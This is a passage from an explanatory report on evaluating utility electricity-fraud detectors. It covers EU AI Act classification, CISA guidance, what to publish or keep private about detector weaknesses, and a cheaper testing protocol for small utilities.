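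These duties match several steps of the protocol, including the attack search and the retraining replay, but the Act doesn't specify how strong the simulated attacker should be or how to check the search. Technical standards may eventually cover both. As of October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

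A billing fraud detector probably isn't high-risk under the Act's category for critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in running services such as electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret a safety component as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. They exclude systems that only support or optimise operations, as well as components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm. Lost revenue is a non-physical harm. The user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical, so the same detector could be classified differently at different utilities.

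None of the electricity examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a fraud detector. The closest is a system that checks photographs of newly installed meters, and the Commission places it outside the category. The best argument for including fraud detectors is that tampered meters cause fires and electric shocks. A utility that used its detector mainly to find dangerous installations would have a weaker case for exclusion, though it could still argue that the detector only suggests where to look.

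This reading is based on draft guidelines, which were open to consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and the final text may differ. Other high-risk categories, such as those for essential services and law enforcement, could matter if a utility used the scores to decide who gets a supply contract, or if police used them to assess suspects. A utility should get legal advice on how it actually uses the detector rather than rely on the label "fraud detection".

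Detectors of false data injection are harder to classify. The Commission counts anomaly detection in grid operations as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns. In another of its examples, anomaly detection is not high-risk because a human operator checks the output and the system has no direct safety function. Systems used solely for cybersecurity are not high-risk either. A tool that warns operators about falsified measurements could resemble all three kinds of system.

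The rules for this group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

CISA's guidance of 3 December 2025, written with partners including agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK, is the closest of these texts to a working procedure. It recommends regular red-team attacks, records of inputs and outputs, human involvement in important decisions, and updating the list of threats to cover manipulated inputs and poisoned data. It also advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, which for a fraud detector means checking the hit rate.

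But the guidance is about operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. A fraud detector usually runs on a utility's business network, so much of the advice applies only by analogy. CISA's sections on testing and oversight don't specify how much the attacker knows, how to measure loss or how to check the red team's search. They recommend continually updating models with new data to reduce errors. For a fraud detector, those updates are also how a thief's false readings get into the training set, so a utility that follows the advice also needs the replay in step 8.

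Regulators may soon ask for evidence of this kind. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators began an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). A dated results table and a version log would be a good start on a response.

### What to publish and what to keep private

Publicity can deter theft, and customers have a fair claim to know how well a system performs if it may lead to inspections of their homes. A utility can safely disclose that it uses a detector and publish the detector's hit rate, its false alarm rates by group, the number of successful appeals and the recall estimated from random visits. It can also state who ran the attack tests and when.

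The utility should keep private the threshold, the exact features, the schedule of random visits, the readings that got past the detector, and any exemption that a thief could copy. The loss figures are a harder case, because publishing that an informed thief can take $540 a year reveals that the detector has a serious weakness, even if it doesn't reveal how to exploit it. The utility could give the full table to its regulator immediately and publish the loss figures after fixing the worst problems.

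The results table also shows how much the utility depends on secrecy. Before retraining, a thief who has full knowledge of detector A steals $115 more a year than one who has to build a substitute for it. For detector B, the difference is only $40. A leak would therefore do less damage to a utility that uses detector B, so that utility can be more open about its detector.

Researchers face different risks than utilities do. Hoque and colleagues released all their code and benchmarks, which lets others check their results without exposing a particular company's customers. A utility could also release its evaluation code while keeping its model and data private.

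A utility must let an accused customer see the evidence, even if it keeps details of the detector secret. It can disclose readings, photographs and a debt calculation in every case, because they reveal little about the detector's threshold. It should also share successful attacks with any other utility that uses the same product. CISA advises that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and a purchase contract could also require them to disclose newly found ways of evading the detector.

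### A version for a small utility

There don't seem to be any published costs for a programme like this, so these figures are guesses. Steps 2 to 9 might take 100 working days, which would cost $80,000 at $800 a day. AI coding tools could reduce that, but someone would still have to check their work. If choosing detector B saves the invented utility about $52,600 a year, as it does when 30% of thieves adapt, the testing would pay for itself in about a year and a half.

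The random visits also cost money. Suppose crews would otherwise use those 1,200 visits on the next names on the list and find thieves 8% of the time, or 96 in a year. At a fraud rate of 1%, the random visits find 12, so the utility misses 84 thefts, worth about $34,000 at $400 each. That is expensive, but without the random visits the utility can't tell whether thieves have learned to avoid the detector.

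With 10,000 meters, 100 thieves and the same average theft, a utility loses only $40,000 a year before it catches anyone. It can't justify spending $80,000 on tests. A reduced version might take 12 days:

1. Write down what the score may be used for, and save a complete copy of the system with its rules.
2. Test it on the most recent year, at the number of visits the crews can make, and count false alarms by group.
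3. Keep one simple rule, such as a minimum total based on the customer's history, for which an analyst can calculate the largest possible theft by hand.
4. Ask the vendor for a full-knowledge attack test by an independent team. If there isn't one, assume that an informed thief can take everything the simple rule allows.
5. Make a few random visits each month and combine the results with those of similar utilities.

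The calculation in the third step replaces most of the attack search, although the limit it gives may be loose. Utilities need to pool the results of their random visits, because a utility that makes five a month makes only 60 a year, and at a fraud rate of 1% these would usually find one thief or none. Twenty utilities doing the same would make 1,200 visits a year. They would need to use the same detector in a similar way, and the pooled result would describe the group better than it describes any one utility.

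Small utilities could also share an attack team, since few will have the skills in-house. Subramaniam (2026), in *From Meters to Machine Learning*, surveyed utilities in the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha and concluded that whether AI delivers results at scale will depend on in-house capacity, good digital infrastructure and compatible data. In the United States, free outside help is also becoming scarcer. CISA has ended six free cybersecurity assessments for infrastructure operators, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026).

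A small utility should keep the human review and the customer's right to contest an accusation. At 50 inspections a month, reviewing every name takes about eight hours, and a false accusation harms a customer just as much when the utility is small.
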